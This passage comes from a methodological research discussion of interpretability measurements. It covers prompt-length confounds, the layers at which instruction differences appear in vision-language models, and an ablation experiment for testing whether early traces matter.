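Finding no effect of length in a small sample is weak evidence that there is none. Usama and Chang report a correlation of 0.40 between token count and the share of changed layers, with p = 0.505, and conclude that length doesn't explain their ranking of prompt categories. The p-value is consistent with a correlation across just five categories, and a test that small could easily miss a strong effect.

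A direct comparison from the same study is more convincing. Safety prompts averaged 15.0 tokens and changed 7.3 percent of layers, while persona prompts averaged 13.8 tokens and changed 50.3 percent. The study of cognitive complexity found no significant difference in length between its groups of questions, but with p = 0.053, this is weak evidence that the lengths were equal.

Matching prompts by length avoids having to assume a shape for the length effect or separate length from task, but it narrows the range of prompts that can be used. A good compromise is to match lengths within each pair and vary them between pairs, for example with both prompts at 10, 15 or 20 tokens. If all three lengths give the same onset, the result doesn't depend on one particular length.

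### An early difference and a late effect can both be real

A difference between two prompts can be detectable in the first layer but affect the answer only much later. Suppose the shape prompt comes before the picture. After one layer, the red heart's image tokens contain a trace of the word "shape" that a sensitive probe can find. Some layers later, the state at those tokens may extend further along the direction for hearts. In still later layers, this information reaches the final token and makes "heart" a more likely answer. A probe for the instruction, a measure of the shape component and a patch at the final token would give three different onset layers, and all three could be right because each method measures a different step.

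Earlier work on vision-language models fits this sequence. *Read Together, Answer Apart* (2026) summarizes that work as showing that visual information moves from the image tokens to the question's tokens in the early to middle layers, and from there to the answer. A patch at the final token has little effect before this information arrives, because later layers still deliver it from the unpatched tokens. This matches what Pola and Balasubramanian saw when they patched the final token.

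In Usama and Chang's results for OLMo-2 7B, different criteria pick out layers that are far apart. The probe succeeds from the first of the 32 layers. On average, 69 percent of the layers fall below the CKA threshold, so the first of them can come no later than about layer 11 on average. The steepest drop in CKA comes after layer 30.

However, an early trace may also be unrelated to the later effect. The word "Please" leaves a trace in the image tokens too, and the model may never use it. Researchers can test this by removing the early difference and checking whether the later one survives. They could take the direction that separates the color and shape prompts at layer 5 and set its component in the image tokens to the average of the two prompts. They would have to repeat the edit over several layers, because the image tokens can pick up the difference again from the instruction at layer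 6. If the shape component still grows as before, the early trace along that direction wasn't necessary. If the growth disappears, but remains after an equally large edit along a random direction, the early difference probably contributed to the answer.
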